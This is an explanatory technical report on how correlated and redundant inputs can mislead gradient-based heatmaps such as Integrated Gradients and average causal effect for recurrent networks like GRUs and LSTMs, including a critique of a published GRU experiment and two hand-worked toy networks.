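# How correlated inputs mislead gradient heatmaps of recurrent networks

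## Heatmaps, recurrent networks and what it means for an input to be unused

A heatmap, also called a saliency map, is a picture that shows how much each input of a neural network influences one output. The inputs are pixels for a photograph, words for a sentence, and measurements over time for a time series. People draw heatmaps because few can interpret a trained network by inspecting the numbers inside it. A doctor may want to see which part of a retinal scan led to a diagnosis, and a programmer may want to catch a network that depends on the wrong thing. Many heatmaps start from a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly.

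These heatmaps become hard to interpret when inputs are correlated, meaning that the value of one helps predict the value of another. An input can then score highly even though other tests suggest that the network doesn't use it. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues found this with a one-unit recurrent network in *Neural Network Attributions* (2019). Whether the heatmap is wrong then depends on what "doesn't use it" means, and the phrase has at least four meanings.

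### How a recurrent network takes in a sequence

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time. It carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At step $t$ it combines the new input $x_t$ with the old hidden state $h_{t-1}$ to produce $h_t$. With one input and one hidden unit, the simplest version is

$$h_t = g(w\,x_t + u\,h_{t-1}), \qquad h_0 = 0,$$

where $g$ is a squashing function such as tanh, $w$ is the input weight and $u$ is the recurrent weight. After the last step, $T$, an output layer turns $h_T$ into the prediction $y$. Whatever the network retains of earlier inputs has to fit into the hidden state, which in a one-unit network is a single number.

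The network uses the same $w$ and $u$ at every step. Writing its loop out as a long chain is called unrolling. According to *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, a network unrolled over $T$ steps is a $T$-layer feedforward network whose layers all share their weights. Unrolling is useful for heatmaps because it turns one input channel into $T$ separate inputs. The values at step 1 and step 3 each get their own score, as two pixels would, although both enter through the same weight.

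A plain network of this kind overwrites its hidden state at every step and so loses old information easily. Gated networks add learned factors between 0 and 1, called gates, that control how far a new input may change the state. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, write the update of a gated recurrent unit (GRU) as

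$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde h_t, \qquad z_t = \sigma(w_z x_t + u_z h_{t-1}).$$

Here $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate for the new state and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) likens the update gate $z_t$ to a mixing valve for hot and cold water. The old state passes through when $z_t$ is near 0, so the new input has little effect, and the candidate replaces the old state when $z_t$ is near 1. The reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate.

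The older long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a separate memory cell, $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t \tilde c_t$. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the previous cell is kept, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content is added. These two amounts can vary independently in the LSTM, whereas the GRU controls both with a single gate. The LSTM also has an output gate $o_t$, which controls how much of the cell appears in the hidden state.

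### From gradient to score

The function $F$ maps all of a network's inputs to one of its outputs. The input gradient of $x_i$ is $\partial F/\partial x_i$ evaluated at the actual input, with every other input held fixed. Gradient times input multiplies this gradient by $x_i$, by analogy with a linear model, where a coefficient times its input's value is that term's contribution to the total.

Both scores fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both scores are zero, even though $x$ is the only input and moved the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), starts from a neutral input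 $x'$, the baseline, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points usually replaces the integral. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) applies all three scores to recurrent networks, with a baseline of zeros and one score per time step.

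A product of two inputs, $F(a,b) = ab$, shows how the scores differ. It is also close to what goes on inside a gated network, where a gate multiplies some other quantity. At $a = 3$, $b = 5$:

| Score | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Gradient times input | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| IG, baseline (2, 2) | 3.5 | 7.5 | 11 |
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

With the baseline at (2, 2), $b$ rises from 2 to 5 along the line and averages 3.5, while $a$ changes by 1, so the score of $a$ is 3.5. If the input's $b$ is raised to 100 and $a$ is unchanged, the score of $a$ rises to 51. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who gave this example, call this misleading because $a$ has the same value and the same baseline in both cases. (The exact score in the first case is 3.5, but they print 3.4985, which is what a sum over 1,000 points gives.) Their criticism is fair if the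 reader wants to know what $a$ does in general, but 51 correctly describes this function along the line to this input, because a small change in $a$ moves the output a lot when $b$ is large.

The rest of this report relies on two properties of IG. First, the scores add up to the change in output between baseline and input, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In the table, 11 is $15 - 4$, the output at (3, 5) minus the output at (2, 2), while the 30 from gradient times input has no such interpretation. Second, an input that the function does not depend on scores exactly zero, because its derivative is zero all along the line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists this as the "dummy" property. An input that the function does depend on can also score zero, because positive and negative stretches of the line can cancel.

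Neither property determines how to split the total among inputs that do matter. Any other smooth path from baseline to input would also satisfy both, but would in general split the total differently. Several proofs single out the straight line, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that each of them fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

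### Why a later step is hard to switch off

In an unrolled network the first input reaches the output only by way of every later hidden state. The chain rule therefore gives its gradient as a product:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_T}\cdot\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial h_2}\cdot\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}\cdot\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial x_1}.$$

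If the factors are mostly smaller than 1, the product shrinks fast. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) notes that when the product goes to zero, a small change to the early state no longer changes the late one. For the LSTM, *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) shows that once the terms with recurrent weights have vanished, each factor is roughly $o_t(1 - \tanh^2 c_t)f_t$. A forget gate of 0.9 at each of 50 steps would on its own leave about half a percent of the effect.

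The chain for $x_3$ has the same factors from step $T$ back to step 4, then ends in $\partial h_3/\partial x_3$. So in a one-unit network, the steps after step 3 can't erase one input's gradient and keep the other's, because they multiply both by the same factors. If the network responds to $x_1$ but not to $x_3$, the difference must arise by the end of step 3. A network with many units is less constrained, since different units can carry different inputs.

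In the plain network, $\partial h_3/\partial x_3$ is the slope of $g$ at step 3 times $w$. The weight cannot be zero, since $x_1$ came in through the same $w$, so a small derivative must come from a small slope. The slope is small when the hidden state has already pushed the unit into a flat part of $g$. The effect of $x_1$ passes through the same flat part, so small changes at step 1 also have little effect on $h_3$. A large change at step 1 can still affect $h_3$ if it sends the unit to the opposite end of its range.

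A gate does this more cleanly. In the GRU, every term of $\partial h_3/\partial x_3$ carries the factor $z_3$, whereas $\partial h_3/\partial h_2$ is close to $1 - z_3$ when $z_3$ is small. At $z_3 = 0.01$, $h_3$ keeps nearly all of the effect of step 1 and takes in very little of step 3. But a sigmoid never reaches zero, so $x_3$ still has some effect on the output, and the dummy property of IG does not constrain its score.

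The gate's weights are also the same at every step. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ have about the same value, as correlated inputs often do, then only the hidden state can close the gate at step 3 after it was open at step 1. The gate blocks $x_3$ because of the inputs before it, and the same weights might let $x_3$ through after different inputs.

### Four meanings of "unused"

In the strictest sense, an input is unused if $F$ does not depend on it, whatever values the other inputs take. IG guarantees an attribution of zero only in this sense. By the argument above, a trained GRU that responds to its first step will practically never leave its third step unused in this sense.

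Under a weaker definition, an input is unused if changing it alone does not affect the output for this example. Hao's occlusion score is one such test, which overwrites one step with zeros and records the change in output. The result depends on the size of the change. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, a small change to $x_2$ has no effect, but lowering it below 1 reduces the output. IG from a zero baseline gives $x_1$ the whole score of 1 and $x_2$ zero. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from economics, gives them ½ each because it averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be switched from baseline to actual value. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

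In the practical sense, an input is unused if changing it alone flips no decisions across the data. A replacement test measures this by overwriting the input with noise or a neutral value in many examples and counting the flips. The test is coarse, since the output of a classifier with a threshold at 0.5 can fall from 0.99 to 0.60 without a flip. It is also misleading for redundant inputs, meaning correlated inputs that carry the same information about the target. If a network adds two such inputs and either one is enough to clear the threshold, testing them one at a time produces no flips and both are classed as unused, even though overwriting both would ruin the predictions.

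In the last meaning, an input is unused if it has no statistical link to the target, which depends only on the data. A network can still respond to such an input, either by accident of training or for a good reason. For example, a suppressor helps only because it shares noise with a useful input. A network can also fail to respond to an input that is strongly linked to the target because it uses a duplicate of it instead.

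The first three meanings run from strongest to weakest. If the function never depends on an input, that input has no effect in any example, and if an input has no effect in any example, it flips no decisions. Neither implication holds in reverse. None of the three meanings determines whether an input is statistically linked to the target, and the presence or absence of such a link doesn't determine which of the three apply.

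### Where correlation can enter

The gradient formula uses only the network and one input, and IG adds a baseline. Scrambling the training data after training would destroy every correlation in it, but the heatmap for a given input and baseline would stay exactly the same. Correlation therefore cannot affect the calculation directly, which leaves only three indirect routes.

Correlations in the training data can affect a heatmap by shaping the weights, since the heatmap displays what the network learned. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a question classifier treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, and the heatmap correctly showed this flaw. When inputs are redundant, a network can rely on them in different proportions with much the same training error, and the random starting weights may determine which proportions it learns. IG depends only on the function the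 network computes, so if two networks get different heatmaps for the same input and baseline, their functions differ somewhere, though perhaps only at inputs that never occur in the data.

Correlation also determines where the inputs and IG's path lie. Suppose two inputs are always both near +1 or both near −1. Every gradient at a real example is then taken near (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), never where the inputs disagree. A baseline of zeros is midway between these points, where there are no data, and training did little to constrain the function along the line from the baseline to either point. A gate that is closed at the example may be open near the baseline. IG then credits an input with an effect that it has along the line but not at the example. The score is correct about the function along that line, but it is a poor answer for a reader who wants to know what the network does at the example.

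The last way correlated inputs can mislead is through the standard used to judge the heatmap. If the designer of an artificial dataset writes the class into three inputs but the network uses only one, a ground truth based on the data marks all three, while a ground truth based on the network marks one. Replacement tests can also mislead, because overwriting one of two redundant inputs produces a combination that never occurred in the data. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the output may drop simply because the network was not trained on anything similar. They report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished artefacts of altered data from faults in the network or the heatmap method. When a heatmap and a replacement test disagree about a trained network, the disagreement alone does not show which of them to distrust.

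## A one-unit GRU whose third input appeared to matter

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the GRU experiment in two paragraphs because their main aim was to introduce a new score, the average causal effect (ACE). They trained a tiny network on artificial sequences and drew one heatmap with Integrated Gradients (IG) and another with ACE. The heatmaps differed on the third input, and a replacement test seemed to show that the ACE heatmap was correct.

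### The sequences and the network

Each sequence has 10 to 15 numbers and belongs to one of two classes with equal probability. The first three numbers come from a normal distribution with mean +1 in class 1 and mean −1 in class 0. Every later number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 in both classes, so only the first three steps carry information about the class. This method of generating sequences resembles one from the 1997 paper that introduced the LSTM. The GRU has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with sigmoid activations, and its accuracy is 98.94%.

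The first three inputs are correlated because they share the class. Each can be written as $x_i = c + e_i$, where $c$ is +1 or −1 and $e_i$ is noise with variance $s^2$ that is independent from step to step. Two of these inputs have only $c$ in common, so their covariance is the variance of $c$, which is 1. Each input has variance $1 + s^2$. The correlation is therefore

$$\mathrm{corr}(x_i, x_j) = \frac{1}{1+s^2}.$$

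Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the noise as $\mathcal N(\cdot, 0.2)$ without saying whether 0.2 is the variance or the standard deviation. The correlation is 0.83 if it is the variance and 0.96 if it is the standard deviation, since $s^2$ is then 0.04. Their published code includes a notebook for the artificial data, so rerunning it could settle the question. Within a single class the correlation is zero in either case, because $c$ is the same for every sequence.

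### Two heatmaps and a replacement test

The IG heatmap gives the first three inputs positive scores and the rest zero, which matches how the authors built the data. The ACE heatmap gives zero to the third input as well as the later ones. The authors concede that this "might seem like an error of the proposed method", and they ran a replacement test to check. In each of three copies of the test data, they overwrote one of the first three inputs with noise around 0, so that it looked like the uninformative later inputs, and then ran the trained GRU on each copy.

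| Input | IG score | ACE score | Predictions changed by overwriting it, per million | Average test error after overwriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.51 | 0.48 | 1,956 | 0.01068 |
| Second | 0.28 | 0.72 | 9 | 0.01072 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.01059 |

The average test error is also 0.01059 when no input is overwritten. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the GRU never uses the third input when it labels a sequence. They say that ACE correctly detected this and that IG missed it because the correlation among the inputs had biased its scores.

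### How ACE arrives at a score

ACE asks what happens to the output, on average, when someone forces one input to a chosen value. Forcing is different from selecting. If one selects the sequences whose first number is close to 1, nearly all of them belong to class 1, so their second numbers are close to 1 too. If one instead takes every sequence and overwrites its first number with 1, the second numbers stay as they were, half of them around +1 and half around −1. Researchers on causality write the forced version as $do(x_i = \alpha)$. For an input $x_i$ that can range from $a_i$ to $b_i$, the score is

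$$\mathrm{ACE}_i(\alpha) = \mathbb E[y \mid do(x_i=\alpha)] \;-\; \frac{1}{b_i-a_i}\int_{a_i}^{b_i}\mathbb E[y \mid do(x_i=\alpha')]\,d\alpha'.$$

The first term is the mean output with the input forced to $\alpha$. The second is the average of that mean over the input's whole range, with every value weighted equally. An input scores zero if the value it is forced to makes no difference to the mean output. A heatmap for one sequence shows each input's ACE at the value that input has in the sequence.

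The obvious way to compute the first term is to force the value in every training example, run the network on each and average the outputs. This takes as many runs as there are examples, for every value of $\alpha$ and every input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replace it with an approximation. They treat the network as a smooth function $f$ of its inputs and expand it to second order around the mean input $\mu$, in which the $i$-th entry is $\alpha$ instead of that input's own mean. Averaging the expansion removes the first-order terms, since deviations from a mean average to zero, and leaves

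$$\mathbb E[y \mid do(x_i=\alpha)] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac12 \sum_{j,k} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}(\mu)\; C_{jk}.$$

Here $C_{jk}$ is the covariance of inputs $j$ and $k$. The row and column of the forced input are zero because an input held at $\alpha$ doesn't vary. The other entries come from the training data. This assumes that the inputs may share a hidden cause but do not cause one another, so forcing one doesn't change the others. Correlation among the other inputs therefore enters ACE through $C$. When the third input is forced, the covariance between the first and second is 1.

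The authors evaluate this formula at evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ and fit a polynomial to the results with Bayesian regression. The polynomial gives the mean output at any other value of $\alpha$, and its integral gives the average to subtract.

Second derivatives are expensive in a network with many inputs, so for large networks they add a shortcut. They split $C$ into directions $v_r$, its eigenvectors scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, and estimate the curvature along each direction from three runs of the network:

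$$v_r^{\top}\,\nabla^2 f(\mu)\,v_r \approx \frac{f(\mu+\epsilon v_r)+f(\mu-\epsilon v_r)-2f(\mu)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The sum over all directions equals the sum in the approximation. On a network with four hidden layers for handwritten digits, the shortcut reduced the time per computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds.

A recurrent network needs a different procedure only if its outputs feed back as later inputs, as when it forecasts a series from its own forecasts. Without such feedback, the method unrolls the network and treats it as feedforward. This simple case should apply to the GRU, which outputs a label and generates no further inputs. With feedback, forcing the input at step $t$ changes the inputs after $t$, so the means and covariances of the training data no longer hold. The method then forces the value in every training sequence, lets the network generate the steps that follow, and computes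 new means and covariances from the results before applying the same formula.

### How good the approximation is for this network

ACE expands around the mean of the data, so it depends on the network's slope and curvature there. In this experiment, the mean is an awkward point to use because almost no data lie near it. The two classes are equally common, so the first three inputs have a mean of 0, but in real sequences all three are near +1 or all three are near −1.

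In a contrived example, $f(a,b) = a\,b^4$ and $b$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. On every real example $b^4$ is 1, so $a$ fully determines the output. But at $b = 0$, the mean of $b$, the function and its second derivative with respect to $b$ are both zero. The approximation therefore gives a mean output of 0 for every value of $a$, and so an ACE of 0 for $a$.

Nothing suggests that the GRU behaves like this function, but the paper does not rule it out. Its appendix compares the three-run shortcut with the exact second-order term on a network for handwritten digits, and the two agree almost perfectly. This supports the shortcut but does not show how far the second-order formula is from the true mean. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) measured a related error for other heatmap methods. The average error of a second-order expansion, as a share of the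 change in output, was 0 for a second-order polynomial, as it must be, and 8.4% and 42% for two other models.

The approximation is unnecessary for a one-unit GRU. A computer can set the third input to a chosen value in a million sequences and average the outputs directly, as the paper does in another experiment with a network that generates digits. The GRU has only about a dozen parameters. If they were published, a reader could work out exactly how the output depends on the third input.

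The second input's ACE of 0.72 is a further reason for doubt. A sigmoid output lies between 0 and 1, so the average that ACE subtracts cannot be negative. Forcing the second input to its value in the displayed sequence must therefore produce a mean output of at least 0.72. Half of all sequences belong to class 0, so even if every class-1 sequence had an output of 1, the class-0 sequences would need an average output of at least 0.44. Forcing this one value would have to bring them, on average, close to changing class.

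In the replacement test, overwriting the same input changed nine predictions in a million. Most of the noise values were close to 0, so the comparison is rough. But if 0.2 is a variance, about 1.3% of them were above 1, so about 6,300 class-0 sequences in every million received a second value typical of class 1, and at most nine of their predictions changed. Unless the heatmap was rescaled, 0.72 is hard to accept as the exact average causal effect of a typical class-1 value.

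### What the replacement test supports

The test does not favour ACE as clearly as the paper suggests. IG ranks the inputs in the same order as the number of changed predictions, with the first input highest and the third lowest. ACE ranks the second input highest and gives it the highest score in either heatmap, although overwriting it changed nine predictions in a million, compared with 1,956 for the first. If zero changes prove that the third input is unused, nine changes nearly prove the same of the second. The error column puts the second input ahead of the first, as ACE does, but only by 0.00004.

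Overwriting even the first input changed only 0.2% of the predictions, as one would expect if the inputs were redundant. If the GRU's decisions depended on just one of the three inputs, overwriting that one would make about half of the predictions wrong. This didn't happen for any of the three. At least two of the inputs must therefore be able to determine the decision, so that the GRU can use one when the other is overwritten. The test doesn't show whether the third input is one of them. A GRU that relied on the first input and used the third as a backup could also show no changes when only the third is overwritten. Overwriting the first and second inputs together would have answered this, because the predictions should then fall to chance if the third input is unused.

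The output can also change without flipping a decision. A fall from 0.99 to 0.79, for example, would fit an IG score of 0.20 but flip no decisions, so that score and a count of zero flipped decisions can both be correct.

The error column might have helped here, but its meaning is unclear. An error of 0.01059 is almost exactly 1 minus the accuracy of 98.94%, so it looks like the share of misclassified sequences. If so, the first row's increase of 0.00009 is 90 extra mistakes per million, which 1,956 changed predictions could produce if about 1,020 were new mistakes and 930 corrected old ones. But the second row would be impossible, because its increase of 0.00013 is 130 extra mistakes per million, and nine changed predictions can add at most nine. Either the two columns measure different things or they come from different data.

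If the errors are shares of misclassified sequences and 0.2 is a variance, the table contradicts the paper's conclusion. If the GRU ignored the third input, it would have only the second to classify by once noise replaced the first. The best rule based on one such input is to check its sign, which is wrong for 1.27% of sequences. The reported error is 1.068%, so the third input must have contributed. The same is true when noise replaces the second input, where the reported error is 1.072%. If 0.2 is a standard deviation, the contradiction disappears, since the sign of a single input is then wrong less than once in a million sequences. But the task is then so easy that the GRU's own error of 1.06% is surprisingly high.

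Another possibility is that "average test error" means the average distance between the output and the correct label. A network that outputs 0.99 for every class-1 sequence and 0.01 for every class-0 sequence makes no mistakes but still has an average distance of 0.01. This would explain how the error can rise when almost no predictions change. It would also make the third row better evidence for the paper's conclusion, because the average output error then stays the same to five decimal places when noise replaces the third input. However, individual errors can still change and cancel out in the average, since a higher output reduces the error for class 1 and increases it for class 0.

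### What the heatmaps leave out

Both heatmaps show only positive scores because all negative scores were set to zero. The zero that ACE gives to the third input could therefore be a negative number, which would mean that forcing the input to this value lowers the mean output. The zeros after step 3 in the IG heatmap could also be negative scores. This display is a poor choice here because the dispute is about whether one score is zero.

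It also complicates a check on the IG scores, which by completeness add up to the change in output between the baseline and the sequence. The three visible scores add up to 0.99. If no negative scores are hidden and Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not rescale the heatmap, the output rises by 0.99 from the baseline to the sequence. Since the output cannot exceed 1, it would then be 0.01 or less at the baseline, and the GRU would classify the baseline as class 0 with great confidence. Yet they write that an ideal reference point lies on the decision boundary, where the prediction is neutral. With a neutral baseline, IG would divide about half as much change among the inputs, and it might divide it differently.

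ACE has no such check because its scores do not have to add up to anything, which the ACE paper accepts as irrelevant in a causal setting. Here, 0.48 and 0.72 add up to 1.20, more than the network's output can ever change. We therefore cannot compare the sizes of ACE and IG scores, only the order of the inputs and whether a score is zero.

### Whether correlation was the cause

The explanation changed between versions of the paper. An earlier preprint attributes the failure of IG to "biases induced by other input neurons", while the final text attributes it to correlation. These are different claims. Because the network combines its inputs, the score of one can depend on the value of another even when the two are statistically independent.

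The paper's own illustration of bias, the product $f(a,b) = ab$, is of this kind. When $b$ rises from 5 to 100 and $a$ stays at 3, the output rises by 285, and the paper attributes all of the increase to $b$. IG with the baseline (2, 2) assigns 47.5 of it to $a$ and 237.5 to $b$. The example shows interaction, meaning that the effect of $a$ depends on the value of $b$. It cannot show correlation, because it involves two individual inputs and no dataset.

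An appendix applies the same argument to plain gradients. At (5, 1000), the gradient is 1000 with respect to the first input and 5 with respect to the second, and the authors object that the second input "in reality" contributes more. The function doesn't support that ranking, because halving either input halves the output and setting either to zero makes the output zero. Calling the larger number the larger contributor requires a standard from outside the function, such as the usual range of each input.

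ACE provides such a standard by averaging over the data. For the product, the mean output with $a$ forced to $\alpha$ is $\alpha$ times the mean of $b$, and here the second-order formula is exact. If $a$ ranges from 0 to 4 and $b$ has a mean of 10, the ACE of $a = 3$ is $(3-2)\times 10 = 10$, whether $b$ is 5 or 100 in a given example. This removes the dependence on $b$ that the paper objects to, but it also removes information. If $b$ has a mean of 0, the ACE of $a$ is 0 for every value of $a$, even though the output changes with $a$ in every example where $b$ is not zero.

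The gates of a GRU also form products, so the experiment involves both interaction and correlation and cannot separate their effects. It used one network trained on one kind of data. Showing that correlation was responsible would require varying it while changing as little else as possible, for example by training many GRUs on data with weaker and stronger links among the first three inputs. Correlation could plausibly explain the IG score of 0.20, since a redundant input can receive credit along the path from the baseline even if it has no effect at the end of that path.

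### Flight data and inputs that cause one another

For the paper's second recurrent experiment, which uses real data, Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained an LSTM with one hidden layer on flight recordings published by NASA. The LSTM predicts an aircraft's next instrument readings from earlier ones. Its outputs become its inputs at the next step, so the experiment requires the version of ACE with feedback. They first estimated that inputs affect predictions up to about 20 seconds later.

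They then compared a normal flight with an anomalous one. A report on the anomalous flight describes a slippery runway on which the pilot could not brake in time, followed by a steep acceleration after touchdown. They used ACE and IG to explain the predicted lateral acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. ACE shows strong effects of lateral acceleration, longitudinal acceleration, pitch and roll up to seven seconds earlier for the anomalous flight, and no particular structure for the normal one. The IG heatmaps for the two flights do not differ strikingly, and the authors count this against IG.

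This is weaker evidence than the GRU experiment because it includes no replacement test and relies on looking at two flights. The report describes what happened to the aircraft, but the heatmap is supposed to describe what the LSTM computes, and an LSTM could predict the acceleration well from readings that the report never mentions. The two ACE heatmaps may also differ simply because one flight had unusual readings. An input's ACE depends on its value and on averages over the training data, so unusual readings can receive unusual scores wherever the mean output keeps changing towards the ends of the input's range.

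In the flight data, one input causes another because the network feeds its outputs back. Inputs can also cause one another in the world, without any connection inside the network. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, give the example of predicting income from education, job role and socioeconomic status. Education affects job role, which affects income. But in an ordinary network, changing the education input doesn't change the job input, so ACE captures only the direct effect of education.

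To fix this, they add the missing links between inputs as trainable connections, following a causal graph that the user supplies, and train them to reproduce each input from its causes. They can then separate the direct effect of education from its indirect effect through the job role. The direct effect is the change in the mean output when education changes and the job role keeps the value it would have had before. The indirect effect is the change in the mean output when education keeps its old value and the job role takes the value that the new education would bring. They describe the total effect as the sum of the two, but in general this holds only if education and job role don't interact in the network.

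On artificial data with a known causal structure, the average error of the estimated total effects was 0.11 for IG, 0.08 for ACE and 0.06 for the new method. On a lung cancer dataset, IG (0.72) came closer to the true effects than ACE (0.78), and the new method came closest (0.54). These comparisons use causal effects in the data as the ground truth, so a heatmap that correctly describes a network would score badly if the network had learned the wrong effects. They therefore don't show whether IG or ACE described the GRU correctly. The extra connections would also make no difference to the GRU sequences, because in them the class determines all three inputs and no input causes another.

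Reddy and colleagues list five other studies that measure learned effects with ACE, but nobody seems to have replicated the GRU experiment or published a criticism of it. *Causal Perspectives in Explaining Neural Network Models* (Balasubramanian, 2022), a workshop presentation by one of the experiment's authors, takes its results for ACE from the flight recordings and a standard dataset of iris flowers.

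## Two small networks worked by hand

Even without the GRU's weights, two simpler networks can show how an input might score on a heatmap when overwriting it changes nothing. Both networks are invented, and all their figures are original calculations, not published results.

The data are a simplified version of the GRU's task, with no noise and no uninformative later steps. Each sequence has three inputs, all +1 in class 1 and all −1 in class 0, and the two classes are equally common. The three inputs are perfectly redundant, since any one of them is enough to identify the class.

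### An adding network and a latching network

Network A adds up its inputs and squashes the total:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad y = \sigma(10\,h_3).$$

On the sequence (1, 1, 1) the hidden state takes the values 1, 2 and 3, and the output is $\sigma(30)$, which is 1 to twelve decimal places. On (−1, −1, −1) the output is 0 to the same precision.

Network B latches, meaning that once its state has reached 1 it stays there:

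$$h_t = h_{t-1} + (1 - h_{t-1})\,g(x_t), \qquad y = h_3.$$

Here $g$ clips its input to the range [0, 1], and the factor $1 - h_{t-1}$ acts as a gate. On (1, 1, 1), the gate is fully open at the first step and the state jumps to 1. The gate is then closed, so the second and third inputs don't change the state. On (−1, −1, −1), $g$ returns 0 at every step, so the state never changes. The same equation describes a GRU whose candidate state is always 1 and whose update gate is $g(x_t)$. In that GRU, the second and third inputs of (1, 1, 1) have no effect because the state already equals the candidate.

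| At the sequence (1, 1, 1) | Network A (adds) | Network B (latches) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00000 | 1 |
| Input gradient, each input | about $10^{-12}$ | 0 |
| IG from a baseline of zeros, each input | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Output with any one input set to 0 | 1.00000 | 1 |
| Output with any two inputs set to 0 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| Output with all three inputs set to 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exact ACE, each input | 0.00002 | 0.375 |
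| ACE from the second-order formula, each input | 0.491 | undefined |

### Overwriting inputs one at a time and together

Overwriting one input at a time makes all three inputs of both networks look unused, because it measures only whether an input is necessary when the others are in place. No single input is necessary here, because the other two keep the output the same. The opposite test starts with all three inputs at 0 and restores one of them to 1, which measures whether that input is sufficient. Each input is sufficient, since restoring it alone gives an output of 0.99995 in network A and 1 in network B.

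Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give an example closely related to network A. Its output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero and setting either input to 0 does not change the output. They conclude that replacement tests can underestimate inputs whose effect has levelled off. An earlier version, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), mentions the gates of recurrent networks as a place where gradients vanish in this way.

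The problem affects a whole family of methods. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) groups occlusion with permutation tests because both remove a single feature from the full set. In an experiment in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022), one feature was a copy of another with a little noise added, and removing features one at a time gave both almost no importance. Photographs are even more redundant. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) points out that deleting one pixel of an object would not change an ideal classifier's score, which is why people often mask whole patches.

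Joint replacement reveals the redundancy because it removes an input's substitutes along with the input. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation, since three inputs have 7 combinations and 15 time steps have 32,767. In practice, someone has to guess which inputs can substitute for one another. Correlations in the data are a reasonable guide, and in the GRU experiment they clearly identify the first three steps.

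A joint test also has limits. It shows that the group matters, but not how much the network relies on each input within it. And the outputs of 0.5 and 0 describe how the two networks behave on a sequence of three zeros, which never occurs in the data.

### Where on the path the IG score arises

Along the straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), all three inputs have the same value $\alpha$, which rises from 0 to 1. The scores are then

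$$\mathrm{IG}_i^{A} = \int_0^1 10\,\sigma'(30\alpha)\,d\alpha = \frac{\sigma(30)-\sigma(0)}{3} \approx \frac16, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i^{B} = \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)^2\,d\alpha = \frac13 .$$

In network A, about 90% of the score comes from the first tenth of the line, before the output levels off, so a sum over widely spaced points can be inaccurate. With 20 evenly spaced points, each at the end of its interval, the sum gives 0.104 per input instead of 0.167. Completeness requires the three scores to add up to the output's rise of 0.5, but these add up to only 0.31.

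In network B, the gate is partly open everywhere between the two ends of the line. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), for example, the state goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, so the third input still raises the state. IG credits the third input for this effect, even though that input has no effect at (1, 1, 1).

A different method would not necessarily do better. The output of network B can be written as

$$y = 1 - \big(1-g(x_1)\big)\big(1-g(x_2)\big)\big(1-g(x_3)\big),$$

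which stays the same when any two inputs trade places. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list Symmetry among the desirable properties of a score: if a function treats two inputs alike, and both have the same value and the same baseline, they should score the same. Together with completeness, this forces a score of ⅓ for each input. The sense in which the network "uses" only the first input is visible in the hidden state, but nothing that compares inputs with outputs can detect it. Even overwriting the first input has no effect, because the second one then sets the latch.

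Network A's scores are half of network B's only because A outputs 0.5 at the baseline and B outputs 0. On the data, their outputs agree to twelve decimal places. If IG instead starts from (−1, −1, −1), which is a real sequence, every input scores ⅓ in both networks. The difference between the two heatmaps therefore reflects how the networks respond to a blank input, which the data do not determine.

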